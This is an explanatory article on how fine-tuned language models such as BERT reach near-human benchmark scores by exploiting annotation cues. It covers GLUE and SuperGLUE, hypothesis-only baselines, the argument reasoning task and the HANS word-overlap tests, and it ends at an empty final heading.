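# Fine-tuned language models outside their training data, and how their benchmark scores compare with human performance

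## What is compared when a fine-tuned model is said to match people

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to score computer systems. Some also have a human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Language models began to exceed these baselines in 2019. By July of that year, the best system on GLUE, a set of nine English tasks, scored 88.4 points, compared with 87.1 for people, as Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues reported in *SuperGLUE* (2019).

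Over the same months, other researchers found that such models failed on questions that any reader of English would call easy. *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (Linzen, 2020) describes a model that scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, yet was likely to conclude that "the detective followed the suspect" implies "the suspect followed the detective". The two findings are compatible because of how researchers train these models and where the test questions come from.

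### From a pretrained network to a classifier

Most of the early cases concern BERT, a model that Google published in October 2018. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe training it in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they trained a neural network on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the word pieces at random, hid most of those, and trained the network to restore the originals from the words on either side. They also trained it to tell whether one sentence followed another in the source. This stage needs no human labeling because the answers are already in the text. The larger version of BERT has 340 million weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network outputs.

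The second stage, fine-tuning, needs labelled examples of one task. This section uses natural language inference (NLI) as its example because so much of the evidence comes from it. The system is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the premise as entailing the hypothesis, contradicting it or leaving it open ("neutral"). One widely used NLI dataset, MNLI (also known as MultiNLI), has about 393,000 such pairs for training. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, quote an MNLI pair with the premise "You outwitted me" and the hypothesis "You have never outwitted me". Its gold label, the answer that the dataset's makers count as correct, is contradiction.

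Both sentences enter BERT as one sequence, with a special marker in front. The last layer produces a list of H numbers at the marker's position (1,024 in the larger version). The researchers add an output layer, a grid of K × H weights, where K is the number of labels. This layer turns the list into one score per label, and a standard function, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities. Fine-tuning then adjusts all the model's weights, old and new, in small steps so that the gold label gets a higher probability. The output layer is the only new part, and for three labels it adds 3,072 weights to the existing 340 million. Devlin and colleagues went over each GLUE dataset three times, tried four step sizes and kept the one that did best on held-out development data. Each of their results can be reproduced in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, Google's specialised hardware.

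Fine-tuning BERT produces a model for one task. For the next task, researchers return to the pretrained network, attach a new output layer and train on a different labelled dataset. "BERT's score" on a benchmark of several tasks therefore summarises the results of several networks, each trained separately from the same pretrained network.

People mostly prompt the large models of 2026 instead of fine-tuning them. They put an instruction or a few examples into the input and leave the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning is still used where a small, cheap model is good enough. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports that fine-tuned BERT-type models matched or beat prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four text classification tasks, at much lower cost. GLUE is also still in use. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) uses it to compare new compact models, and *ltzGLUE* (2026) adapts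 the format to Luxembourgish, where prompted models kept up with fine-tuned ones only on the coarser tasks.

### What an ordinary test set measures

The makers of a dataset usually collect one pool of examples and split it at random into training and test parts. McCoy, Min and Linzen call success on the test part in-distribution generalisation. The test items are new to the model, but they come from the same source and were collected by the same procedure as the training items. Out-of-distribution generalisation is success on examples from a different source or procedure. Testing on a random split shows whether a model has merely memorised its training examples, but not whether it relies on a quirk of the whole pool, because the quirk is in both parts.

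Linzen explains how one such quirk gets in. The makers of NLI datasets paid crowdworkers to write a sentence that contradicts a given one, and a quick way to do this is to insert "not", changing "the man is sleeping" to "the man is not sleeping". Workers who have to write an entailed sentence seldom use the word. So "not" in the hypothesis becomes a cue, a surface feature that goes with one label without justifying it. A sentence with "not" can also be entailed, as "the man is not sleeping" is by "the man is awake". *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (2023) reports that MNLI training pairs with a negation word include 11,158 contradictions and 1,521 entailments. Among pairs without one, entailments are slightly more common than contradictions.

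A decision rule built on cues is a shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines as a rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. As a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but did no better than chance once position no longer indicated the answer. At least three rules fit the original pictures (classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels), and no number of further pictures from the same source would have distinguished them.

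A network can settle on a crude rule because training only pushes it towards right answers on the training examples. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) point out in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that if a rule of thumb already gives those answers most of the time, there is little pressure to learn anything more demanding.

### One score, two kinds of item

A little arithmetic shows how much a test score can hide. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer on a share p of the test items. Let a1 be the model's accuracy on those items and a2 its accuracy on the remaining ones. Then:

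accuracy = p × a1 + (1 − p) × a2

A model that follows the shortcut nearly all the time would correctly answer roughly 90% of the items where the shortcut works (a1 = 0.9) and 10% of those where it fails (a2 = 0.1). On a test set where the shortcut works for 95% of the items, it scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. The same model scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50 on a test set where the shortcut works for half of the items. Researchers build challenge sets so that the shortcut always gives the wrong answer. The share of items where it works (p) is then zero, and the model scores 0.10.

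A model's overall score isn't enough to work out its accuracy on each kind of item. This model scores 86%, but so would one that gets 86% on both kinds, and that model would keep the same score on any mixture of them.

The same applies to comparisons with people. If annotators get 92% on either kind of item and a model has a1 = 0.98 and a2 = 0.1, the model scores higher than the annotators at p = 0.95, with 93.6%. At p = 0.5, it scores 54%, while the annotators still score 92%. Describing the model as "above human level" would be accurate for the first test but would not be a good guide to its performance on the second.

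Those figures are invented, but Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) measured a real case in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and sorted the test items into six groups, by label and by whether a negation word occurred. Accuracy was 82.5% overall and 65.7% on the worst group. The drop is much smaller than in the invented example, and 65.7% is still far above the one in three expected from guessing, which suggests that the cue influenced BERT's answers but did not fully determine them.

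Sagawa and colleagues next changed the training to minimise the error on whichever group was doing worst, and stopped it early. Accuracy on the worst group was 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for ordinary training that was also stopped early. Overall accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%, so a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by test score, would place the model with more even accuracy across groups second if it ranked by average.

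### GLUE and SuperGLUE

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) combined nine existing datasets into the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE). SuperGLUE followed in 2019 with eight tasks, after models had left little room for improvement on GLUE.

| Benchmark | Task | What the system decides | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,500 |
| GLUE | SST-2 | whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 67,000 |
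| GLUE | MRPC | whether two news sentences mean the same | 3,700 |
| GLUE | QQP | whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 364,000 |
| GLUE | STS-B | how similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 | 7,000 |
| GLUE | MNLI | entailment, contradiction or neutral | 393,000 |
| GLUE | QNLI | whether a Wikipedia sentence contains the answer to a question | 105,000 |
| both | RTE | entailment or not | 2,500 |
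| GLUE | WNLI | what a pronoun refers to, recast as NLI | 634 |
| SuperGLUE | BoolQ | the answer to a yes/no question about a passage | 9,427 |
| SuperGLUE | CB | NLI on a clause embedded in a short text | 250 |
| SuperGLUE | COPA | which of two options is the cause or effect of an event | 400 |
| SuperGLUE | MultiRC | which candidate answers about a paragraph are true | 5,100 |
| SuperGLUE | ReCoRD | which name fills a gap in a statement about a news story | 101,000 |
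| SuperGLUE | WiC | whether a word has the same sense in two contexts | 6,000 |
| SuperGLUE | WSC | whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 554 |

The test labels are hidden, so entrants run their system on unlabelled items and upload the predictions to a website, which computes the scores. SuperGLUE also limits each user to two submissions a day and six a month, to prevent anyone from tuning a system by trial and error against the hidden labels. These measures protect well against cheating and overfitting, but they don't stop a system from relying on cues, because a cue that predicts the public training labels predicts the hidden test labels about as well.

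Both benchmarks first average the metrics of any task that has two, then average the task scores with equal weight. WNLI's 146 test items therefore count as much as QQP's 391,000. Because of this weighting, and because some task scores are not percentages of correct answers, a GLUE score of 87 does not mean that a person or model answered 87% of the questions correctly. CoLA, for example, uses a correlation coefficient on which uninformed guessing gets 0.

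GLUE partly tests models outside their training distribution. Half of the MNLI score comes from a "mismatched" section, whose premises are from genres absent from the training data. Devlin and colleagues' larger BERT scored almost as well there (85.9%) as on the matched section (86.7%). This is good evidence that the model could handle new subject matter, but weaker evidence that it didn't rely on shortcuts, because crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses in the same way for every genre. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen make a similar point about a different cue, overlap in wording between the premise and the hypothesis. They conjecture that MNLI has few counterexamples to this cue because of the crowdsourcing method, not because of any one genre.

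How Wang and colleagues chose SuperGLUE's tasks also affects the comparison with people. They received about 30 proposals and tried the ones that met their other criteria on both a BERT-based system and human annotators. They then dropped the tasks that people found too hard without extensive training and those that were too easy for the model. Selecting tasks this way deliberately created some of the gap between people, who scored 89.8 when the benchmark opened, and the best BERT baseline, which scored 71.5.

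### The argument in the GPT-3 paper

OpenAI tested GPT-3 by prompting alone when it introduced the model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons for not fine-tuning it, including a short argument about what fine-tuned scores mean. The argument contains three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Brown and colleagues claim that fine-tuning on narrow data encourages models to learn shortcuts. Pretraining favours very large networks, which are then fine-tuned on a very narrow set of examples, and the scope for exploiting accidental correlations grows with both the power of the model and the narrowness of the data. Brown and colleagues did not test this, as they never fine-tuned GPT-3. They cite McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, along with *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and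 colleagues, 2019). Their support for the role of size is weaker, because the finding they cite is that larger models do not necessarily generalise better out of distribution, which does not show that larger models do worse.

Recent work on video models supports the part of the claim about narrowness. In *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning a model that answers questions about videos did not improve its accuracy on one test, but raised its accuracy without the video by 17.0 points. On another dataset, fine-tuning increased how much the video helped the model. So narrow training can teach a shortcut instead of the skill, or alongside it.

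The next claim is that a fine-tuned model's benchmark score, even one nominally at human level, "may exaggerate actual performance on the underlying task". The mixture formula shows how this could happen. Whether a score is exaggerated, and by how much, depends on the real values of p and a2 for that dataset, which have to come from tests on other data.

Brown and colleagues say that the use of spurious features can make the comparison with people unfair. Linzen reaches the same conclusion for a separate reason, which would apply even to a model that used no spurious features. Before the test, the model sees hundreds of thousands of examples of the process that generated the test items, whereas human annotators have to rely on their general command of the language. The model's advantage is clearest where the right label is a matter of convention. For example, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen note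 that if the actor was helped by the judge, one could defend either "neutral" or "contradiction" as the label for the claim that the actor helped the judge. A fine-tuned model has had ample opportunity to learn which label a dataset's annotators tend to choose in such cases, while a newcomer with a page of instructions has to guess.

Brown and colleagues add that people can do most new language tasks reasonably well after a brief instruction or a couple of examples. They infer that the fairest comparison gives the model one example or just an instruction, although GPT-3 often scored below the best fine-tuned models under those conditions. They observe that crowdworkers commonly get about the same preparation as a model given a description and one example. Such a comparison evens out preparation for the task but not earlier exposure to language. They acknowledge that GPT-3's pretraining included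 far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime.

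## Near-human scores from single words: the argument task and hypothesis-only tests

An NLI label describes how two sentences are related, so a system that is given only one of them should not be able to work out the label. In 2018, two groups of researchers used this to test the datasets. They trained a classifier on the hypotheses and gold labels alone and compared its accuracy with the majority-class rate, which is the score for giving every item the most common label. If the classifier beats that rate, the hypotheses contain clues to their labels.

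Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used fastText, a simple classifier that considers words and pairs of neighbouring words but ignores sentence structure. On SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 pairs whose premises are photo captions, it got 67.0% right, against a majority-class rate of 34.3%. On MNLI it got 53.9% on the matched section and 52.3% on the mismatched one, against majority-class rates of about 35% on both sections. The small difference between the sections suggests that most of the cues don't depend on genre.

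In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural network. The network beat the majority-class rate on six of them. The MNLI figures below are for development data because the test labels are hidden.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses come from | Majority class (%) | Hypothesis only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
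| SNLI | crowdworkers wrote them | 34.3 | 69.0 |
| MNLI (matched) | crowdworkers wrote them | 35.5 | 55.5 |
| SPR | templates about the people and things in a sentence | 65.4 | 86.6 |
| SciTail | school science questions and their answers | 60.0 | 66.6 |
| JOCI | automatic generation | 57.3 | 62.6 |
| FN+ | the premise with one word replaced | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| DPR | the premise with its pronoun replaced by a noun | 50.0 | 50.0 |
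| ADD-1 | the premise with an adjective added or removed | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| SICK | rules applied to existing sentences | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | simplified photo captions | 42.4 | 42.4 |

A high score in the last column does not always indicate a flaw. On SPR, the hypothesis-only network beat the best published result for a system given both sentences (80.6%), but many SPR hypotheses are true or false whatever the premise. For example, "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false. Getting these right takes some knowledge of the world. On FN+, the network could rely on grammar instead, because replacing a word with a bad paraphrase often produces an ungrammatical sentence, and those sentences are usually labelled "not entailed".

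### How writing habits become cues

The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MNLI, where crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. For each premise, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. Gururangan and colleagues use the term "annotation artifacts" for the patterns this procedure leaves in the data, and they trace several of them to workers' time-saving habits.

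Workers often wrote a true sentence by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". They wrote sentences that might be true by adding a purpose or a cause, which makes "because" a cue for the neutral label. They wrote false ones by using a negation or describing the people in the photo as asleep, which contradicts nearly any activity. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since SNLI's guidelines gave the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with the entailed sentence "There are animals outdoors" and a neutral one in which puppies run "to catch a stick".

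Poliak and colleagues measured how strongly a word w goes with a label l:

p(l | w) = number of hypotheses with w and label l / number of hypotheses with w

In their SNLI counts, all 52 hypotheses with "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 with "sleeping". No single word like these is common enough to account for a score of 67%. Gururangan and colleagues note that even the most predictive words are infrequent and that workers had many different habits, some of which affected length. For example, half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral.

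This variety makes the cues hard to remove afterwards. If a dataset's makers deleted every contradiction containing "no", the word would remain in entailed and neutral sentences and become a cue for those labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the cues across labels instead.

### Available cues and used cues

A hypothesis-only score shows that a dataset contains cues, but not that a model trained on both sentences uses them. To test whether models do, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into "easy" items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. They then tested three NLI models that predate BERT. The best of them scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones, which is still far better than guessing. The gap between easy and hard items suggests that the model relied on cues, although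 items with unusual hypotheses may be harder for other reasons.

The evidence on whether BERT relied on single-sentence cues is mixed. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports that BERT and two similar models scored about 35% on MNLI, the majority-class rate, when the premises were removed from the test items. An older type of network scored 45%. This is weak evidence that BERT did not use the cues, because a model trained on pairs may behave oddly when half of its input is missing. Sagawa and colleagues' results by group suggest that negation did influence BERT when the premise was present. However, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites 2022 work by Srikanth and Rudinger in which models trained on full pairs did not necessarily rely on single-sentence cues.

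### The argument task

*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017) introduced a dataset built from readers' comments on New York Times debates. It allowed a more decisive test because its design makes it possible to cancel many of the cues. Each item has a claim, a reason for the claim and two candidate warrants. A warrant is the unstated assumption that connects the reason to the claim, and the task is to pick the right one.

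In one item, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one, called the alternative, is that they all do. If the alternative were true, the reason would support the opposite claim, because people could not really avoid Google.

Crowdworkers wrote the alternatives first, then changed each as little as possible to make it a warrant for the original claim. The dataset has 1,970 items: 1,210 for training, 316 for development and 444 for testing.

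To measure human performance, Habernal and colleagues gave 173 people recruited online ten questions each from a sample of 100 test items. The average score was 79.8%. Participants who reported extensive formal training in reasoning, logic or argumentation averaged 90.9%. Later papers call these scores "untrained" and "trained", which is slightly misleading because the 79.8% includes the trained participants, so people without extensive training averaged somewhat less. Even the "trained" participants had studied argument in general, whereas the models were trained on 1,210 examples of this particular task.

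Twenty-one systems entered a public competition on the dataset in 2018. According to the organisers' summary, *SemEval-2018 Task 12*, the best scored 71.2% and many barely beat the 50% expected from guessing.

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) fine-tuned the larger version of BERT on the task. Their model processes the claim and reason with one warrant at a time, produces a number for each combination, and picks the warrant with the higher number. The best of 20 training runs with different random seeds scored 77.0% on the test set, about three points below the human average.

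That comparison is between the best of 20 runs and an average person. The median run scored 71.2%, and five runs failed to learn even the training items properly. Still, Niven and Kao found 77% suspiciously high. Solving the Google item requires knowing that Google is a search engine and how redirection affects consumer choice, and the training had not directly supplied that knowledge.

### Measuring the word "not"

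Niven and Kao looked for words that occur more often in correct warrants than in wrong ones. They defined three measures for a cue k in a dataset of n items:

applicability(k) = number of items in which k is in one warrant but not the other

productivity(k) = number of those items in which the warrant with k is correct / applicability(k)

coverage(k) = applicability(k) / n

Each item has two warrants to choose from, so a cue helps if its productivity is above 0.5. The strongest single-word cue was "not". Over the whole dataset, it applies to about 1,260 of the 1,970 items (a coverage of 0.64) and points to the correct warrant in about 770 of those (a productivity of 0.61).

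These figures also determine the expected accuracy of a simple rule that chooses the warrant containing "not" when only one does and guesses otherwise. That accuracy is coverage × productivity + (1 − coverage) × 0.5.

| Part of the dataset | Productivity of "not" | Coverage of "not" | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.65 | 0.66 | 60% |
| Development | 0.62 | 0.44 | 55% |
| Test | 0.52 | 0.77 | 52% |
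| All | 0.61 | 0.64 | 57% |

In *Reproduction and Revival of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, Rodrigues, Branco and colleagues (2020) attribute the cue to annotators who inserted "not" to turn one warrant into its opposite. Because the annotators wrote the alternative warrant first, the "not" would tend to end up in the correct one.

The rule scores only 52% on the test set, so "not" alone cannot explain BERT's 77%. Niven and Kao found other useful words, including "is", "do" and "are", and word pairs such as "will not". They also found that, on the items that were easy for each model, BERT depended on "not" less than two simpler networks did. They concluded that BERT had learned when to ignore "not" and use subtler combinations of cues.

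### Leaving out the argument

Niven and Kao retrained BERT on incomplete items to test how well it could do without the argument. When an item lacks both the claim and the reason, a warrant has no argument to complete.

| What BERT was given | Median run (%) | Best run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 71.2 | 77.0 |
| Reason and warrants | 57.4 | 75.0 |
| Claim and warrants | 50.3 | 73.2 |
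| Warrants only | 67.5 | 71.2 |

BERT's best run reached 71% from the warrants alone. Niven and Kao account for the remaining six points by adding the four points gained with the reason to the two gained with the claim, and conclude that cues explain BERT's entire score. This sum is not very strong evidence, because it combines the best runs of four separate experiments. The medians don't add up this way, since adding only the claim or only the reason lowered them. The experiment does show that BERT could come within six points of its best score without any argument to assess.

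### Cancelling the cues

Niven and Kao next built what they call an adversarial dataset. For every item, they added a copy with the claim negated and the correct answer swapped. In the copy of the Google item, the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, the reason is unchanged, and the correct warrant is now that all other search engines redirect to Google. The swap is valid because the crowdworkers had written each alternative warrant to support the opposite claim. Most of the negated claims were already in the original dataset, and a native English speaker wrote the rest.

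Each pair of warrants now occurs twice, with a different correct answer each time. A model that uses only the warrants makes the same choice both times, so it is right once and wrong once. If it got 77% of the original items right, it would get 23% of the copies right and score 50% overall. This holds for any preference between the warrants, whether it comes from "not", from a subtler pattern or from one warrant sounding more plausible. Adding the reason doesn't help, because it is the same in both versions, so a model has to use the claim to score above 50%.

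Niven and Kao trained BERT on the original items plus copies with the two warrants swapped, and tested it on the balanced set. The median run scored 50.5% and the best 53.3%. They later fixed a bug in how their code set the random seeds and reran the experiments. The best scores were then 77.5% on the original test set and 53.9% on the balanced one.

In *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, a 2019 essay in The Gradient, Benjamin Heinzerling objects to the word "adversarial", which usually describes items that mislead a model. Here the cues are uninformative rather than misleading, so a model that relies on them falls to chance instead of below it. Heinzerling still accepts the main finding and recommends that makers of new datasets routinely test models on incomplete inputs.

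The balanced test shows that the 77% was not evidence of argument comprehension. A model that had learned how claims, reasons and warrants fit together would have handled a negated claim. Niven and Kao write that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension", which is fair for these fine-tuned models. BERT may still have been able to learn the task, because the original training data did little to train it to use the claim.

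### Training on better data

In a corrected version of their paper, Niven and Kao report that balancing the training data as well raised BERT's score above chance. They attribute the improvement to further cues in the combinations of claims and warrants, so they kept the original items for training in their main experiment. In *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues also found superficial cues in COPA, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, and evidence that BERT exploits them. They made a balanced version of that dataset.

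Rodrigues and colleagues reran six of the 2018 competition systems on the balanced argument data. The winner's score fell from 71.4% to 50.0%. The highest score on the balanced data was 55.5%, from a system first trained on MNLI.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested pretrained models without fine-tuning. They inserted each warrant into the argument and chose the version whose words the model gave the higher probability. The larger BERT scored 47.7% on the original items and 51.7% on the balanced ones, so its high score in Niven and Kao's experiment depended on what it learned during fine-tuning. The larger version of RoBERTa, a model with BERT's design but much more pretraining text, scored 59.9% on the balanced items.

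Fine-tuned models did much better by 2021. In *Shortcutted Commonsense*, Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned five models on the balanced data and averaged five runs of each. RoBERTa scored 81.5%, T5 (a Google model with about twice as many weights) 74.3% and GPT-2 54.0%. RoBERTa's score is not directly comparable with BERT's 53%, because both the model and the training data had changed. It also does not show that RoBERTa did better than the average person, who scored 79.8%, because Habernal and colleagues tested people only on the original items.

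Branco and colleagues also found that RoBERTa scored nearly as well with part of the input missing, which they treat as a sign of shortcuts. On balanced items, such a score is possible only if the remaining input includes the claim. A claim and two warrants are sometimes enough for a sensible guess. Someone who reads that Google is a harmful monopoly can guess, without seeing the reason, that the matching warrant is the one about forced redirection. A high score on claims and warrants could therefore come from word patterns, real knowledge or both. A stricter test would keep the claim and both warrants fixed and change only the reason, so that the correct answer depended on the reason.

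## BERT on sentence inference: word overlap and a hundred training runs

A hypothesis-only test can reveal cues within the hypothesis, but not shortcuts that depend on comparing it with the premise. For example, a model could answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, which uses both sentences but ignores who did what to whom. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen suspected that models trained on MNLI did something like this, and in 2019 they tested the idea with HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a set of 30,000 sentence pairs.

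### Three heuristics and their exceptions

HANS targets three heuristics, or rules of thumb. A model with the lexical overlap heuristic assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of the premise's words, in any order. The subsequence heuristic covers only hypotheses that are an unbroken run of words from the premise, and the constituent heuristic covers only runs that are also a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause. Each heuristic often works but has exceptions.

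| Heuristic | "Entailment" is right | "Entailment" is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The judge called the lawyer. → The lawyer called the judge. |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | The lawyers resigned, or the artist slept. → The artist slept. |

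A complete clause from the premise is also an unbroken run of its words, and any such run overlaps fully with the premise. A model that relies on lexical overlap alone therefore gets the exceptions to all three heuristics wrong.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen wrote ten templates for each heuristic, five where it gives the right answer and five where it doesn't. The template for subject-object swaps, for example, pairs "The N1 V the N2" with "The N2 V the N1", where N stands for a noun and V for a verb. They generated 1,000 items from each of the 30 templates by filling in the slots. The items where the heuristic works serve as a control, because a model that answers "non-entailment" whenever two sentences look alike would get them wrong.

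HANS also limits its nouns to ones that make sense with all its verbs, mostly people who can call, visit or advise one another. Otherwise, given the premise "the student read the book", a model could reject "the book read the student" as absurd without comparing the sentences. The verbs had to occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training data in each relevant construction, so that a model would not fail merely because a usage was new to it.

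HANS has only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", because the line between "neutral" and "contradiction" was often unclear for these sentences. An MNLI model's answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as "non-entailment". Random guessing scores 50%.

### What BERT got wrong

The smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 84% on the MNLI test set. On HANS, it scored between 95% and 99% on the three groups of items where a heuristic gives the right answer. On the three groups where the heuristic gives the wrong answer, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents. Its average over all six groups was about 55%, but nearly all its errors were in the last three.

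BERT scored 0% on subject-object swaps. It also scored 0% when the premise was passive and the hypothesis reversed the roles, as in concluding from "The senators were helped by the managers" that the senators helped the managers. It did better on a few kinds of exception. For example, it got about half the items right when the hypothesis repeated a clause that followed a word like "if" or "unless".

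McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen also tested three older kinds of network, and none exceeded 11% on any of the three groups of exceptions. Much of MNLI evidently doesn't depend on word order, since one of these networks has no information about it and still scored 72%. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) shuffled the words of MNLI items and found that four later open-weight language models kept 32–52% of their above-chance performance.

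### Why training does not correct the shortcut

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen searched the MNLI training data for pairs that fit each heuristic and counted how often the gold label was "entailment". The lexical overlap counts below include the subsequence cases, which include the constituent cases.

| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | Share supporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
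| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

The 261 exceptions to lexical overlap are less than 0.1% of the 392,702 training pairs. If a model answered "entailment" to every pair with full overlap and got everything else right, its training accuracy would still be 99.93%. Learning to handle the exceptions would therefore barely improve accuracy in fine-tuning or on the ordinary test. If exceptions are equally rare in MNLI's matched development section, they make up only about seven of its 9,815 items.

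In 133 of those 261 pairs, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get these right without giving up the heuristic, by also learning that a negation in the premise alone means contradiction. That would leave 128 training pairs as evidence that it needs to pay attention to grammar.

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* that the imbalance is another result of crowdworkers saving effort, since the easiest way to write an entailed sentence is to reuse the premise's words.

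These counts explain well why training fails to correct the shortcut. They explain less fully why BERT learns it, because pairs with full overlap make up only 0.6% of the training data. BERT may also have learned it from the many pairs with partial overlap, which the counts leave out.

### How people do on HANS

BERT's errors would matter less if people found these items confusing too, so McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen recruited 200 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and had each judge 57 HANS items. They mixed in ten very easy controls, such as pairs of identical sentences, and excluded the 105 people who got any of these wrong. The other 95 averaged 76% accuracy, and three linguists who hadn't heard of the project averaged 97%.

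Crowdworkers from the same marketplace had scored 92% on MNLI, so HANS is harder for people as well. Some of its constructions are known to mislead readers. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen cite an experiment in which people read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some then answered that Jerry had played the violin.

The crowdworkers' errors did not follow the heuristics, however. The crowdworkers got 75% right where the answer was "entailment" and 77% where it was "non-entailment". BERT averaged 97% on the "entailment" half of HANS, where the shortcut works, and 12% on the "non-entailment" half.

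By the formula in the first section, BERT would score higher overall than the crowdworkers if the heuristics gave the right answer on more than about 74% of the items. At 89%, the rate among MNLI's overlap pairs, BERT would score 88% and the crowdworkers 75%. These figures are rough because the crowdworkers judged a sample with a different balance of constructions.

### A weak model or uninformative data

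BERT's failure has two obvious explanations. Pretraining may not have given it the grammatical information it needs, or it may have that information but not use it, because little in MNLI shows that grammar matters for inference. Min and colleagues call these the "representational inadequacy" and "missed connection" hypotheses, and point out that the first could be true of some constructions and the second of others.

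McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had reasons to suspect the data. They cite Yoav Goldberg's finding that BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires at least some ability to tell subjects from objects. To test their suspicion, they added 30,000 new HANS-style items to MNLI and trained the models again. BERT then scored 100%, to the nearest point, on all six groups of HANS items, and its MNLI score was 84.4%, compared with 84.1% before. The network that ignores word order still scored only 26% on the exceptions to lexical overlap, so its failure was partly due to the model itself.

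BERT's perfect score could simply mean that it had memorised the 30 templates. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen checked this with five further experiments, each of which left six templates out of the added data and then tested the model on them. The results were very uneven:

| Template left out of the added data | Correct answer | BERT trained on MNLI only (%) | BERT with other templates added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
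| Subject-object swap | non-entailment | 0 | 100 |
| Prepositional phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors") | non-entailment | 25 | 97 |
| Relative clause ("The actors called the banker who the tourists saw") | non-entailment | 18 | 84 |
| Two nouns joined by "and", with the roles changed | non-entailment | 39 | 8 |
| Passive with the roles reversed | non-entailment | 0 | 0 |
| Passive with the roles preserved | entailment | 100 | 0 |
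| Clause after a word like "because" | entailment | 100 | 3 |

BERT's 100% accuracy on swaps is good evidence that it could apply what it learned to a construction missing from the added data. But when the researchers withheld the entailed passives, the only passives left in the added data were non-entailed. BERT apparently replaced its old shortcut with a new one, that a passive premise means "non-entailment", and its accuracy on the withheld items fell from 100% to zero.

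McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen also tested BERT on a separate dataset of comparisons. A sentence might say that one animal is not nastier than another, and the hypothesis might swap the two animals. The HANS-style training raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed items from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. The researchers suggest that long sentences improved less because most HANS sentences are short.

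### Learning from a few hundred examples

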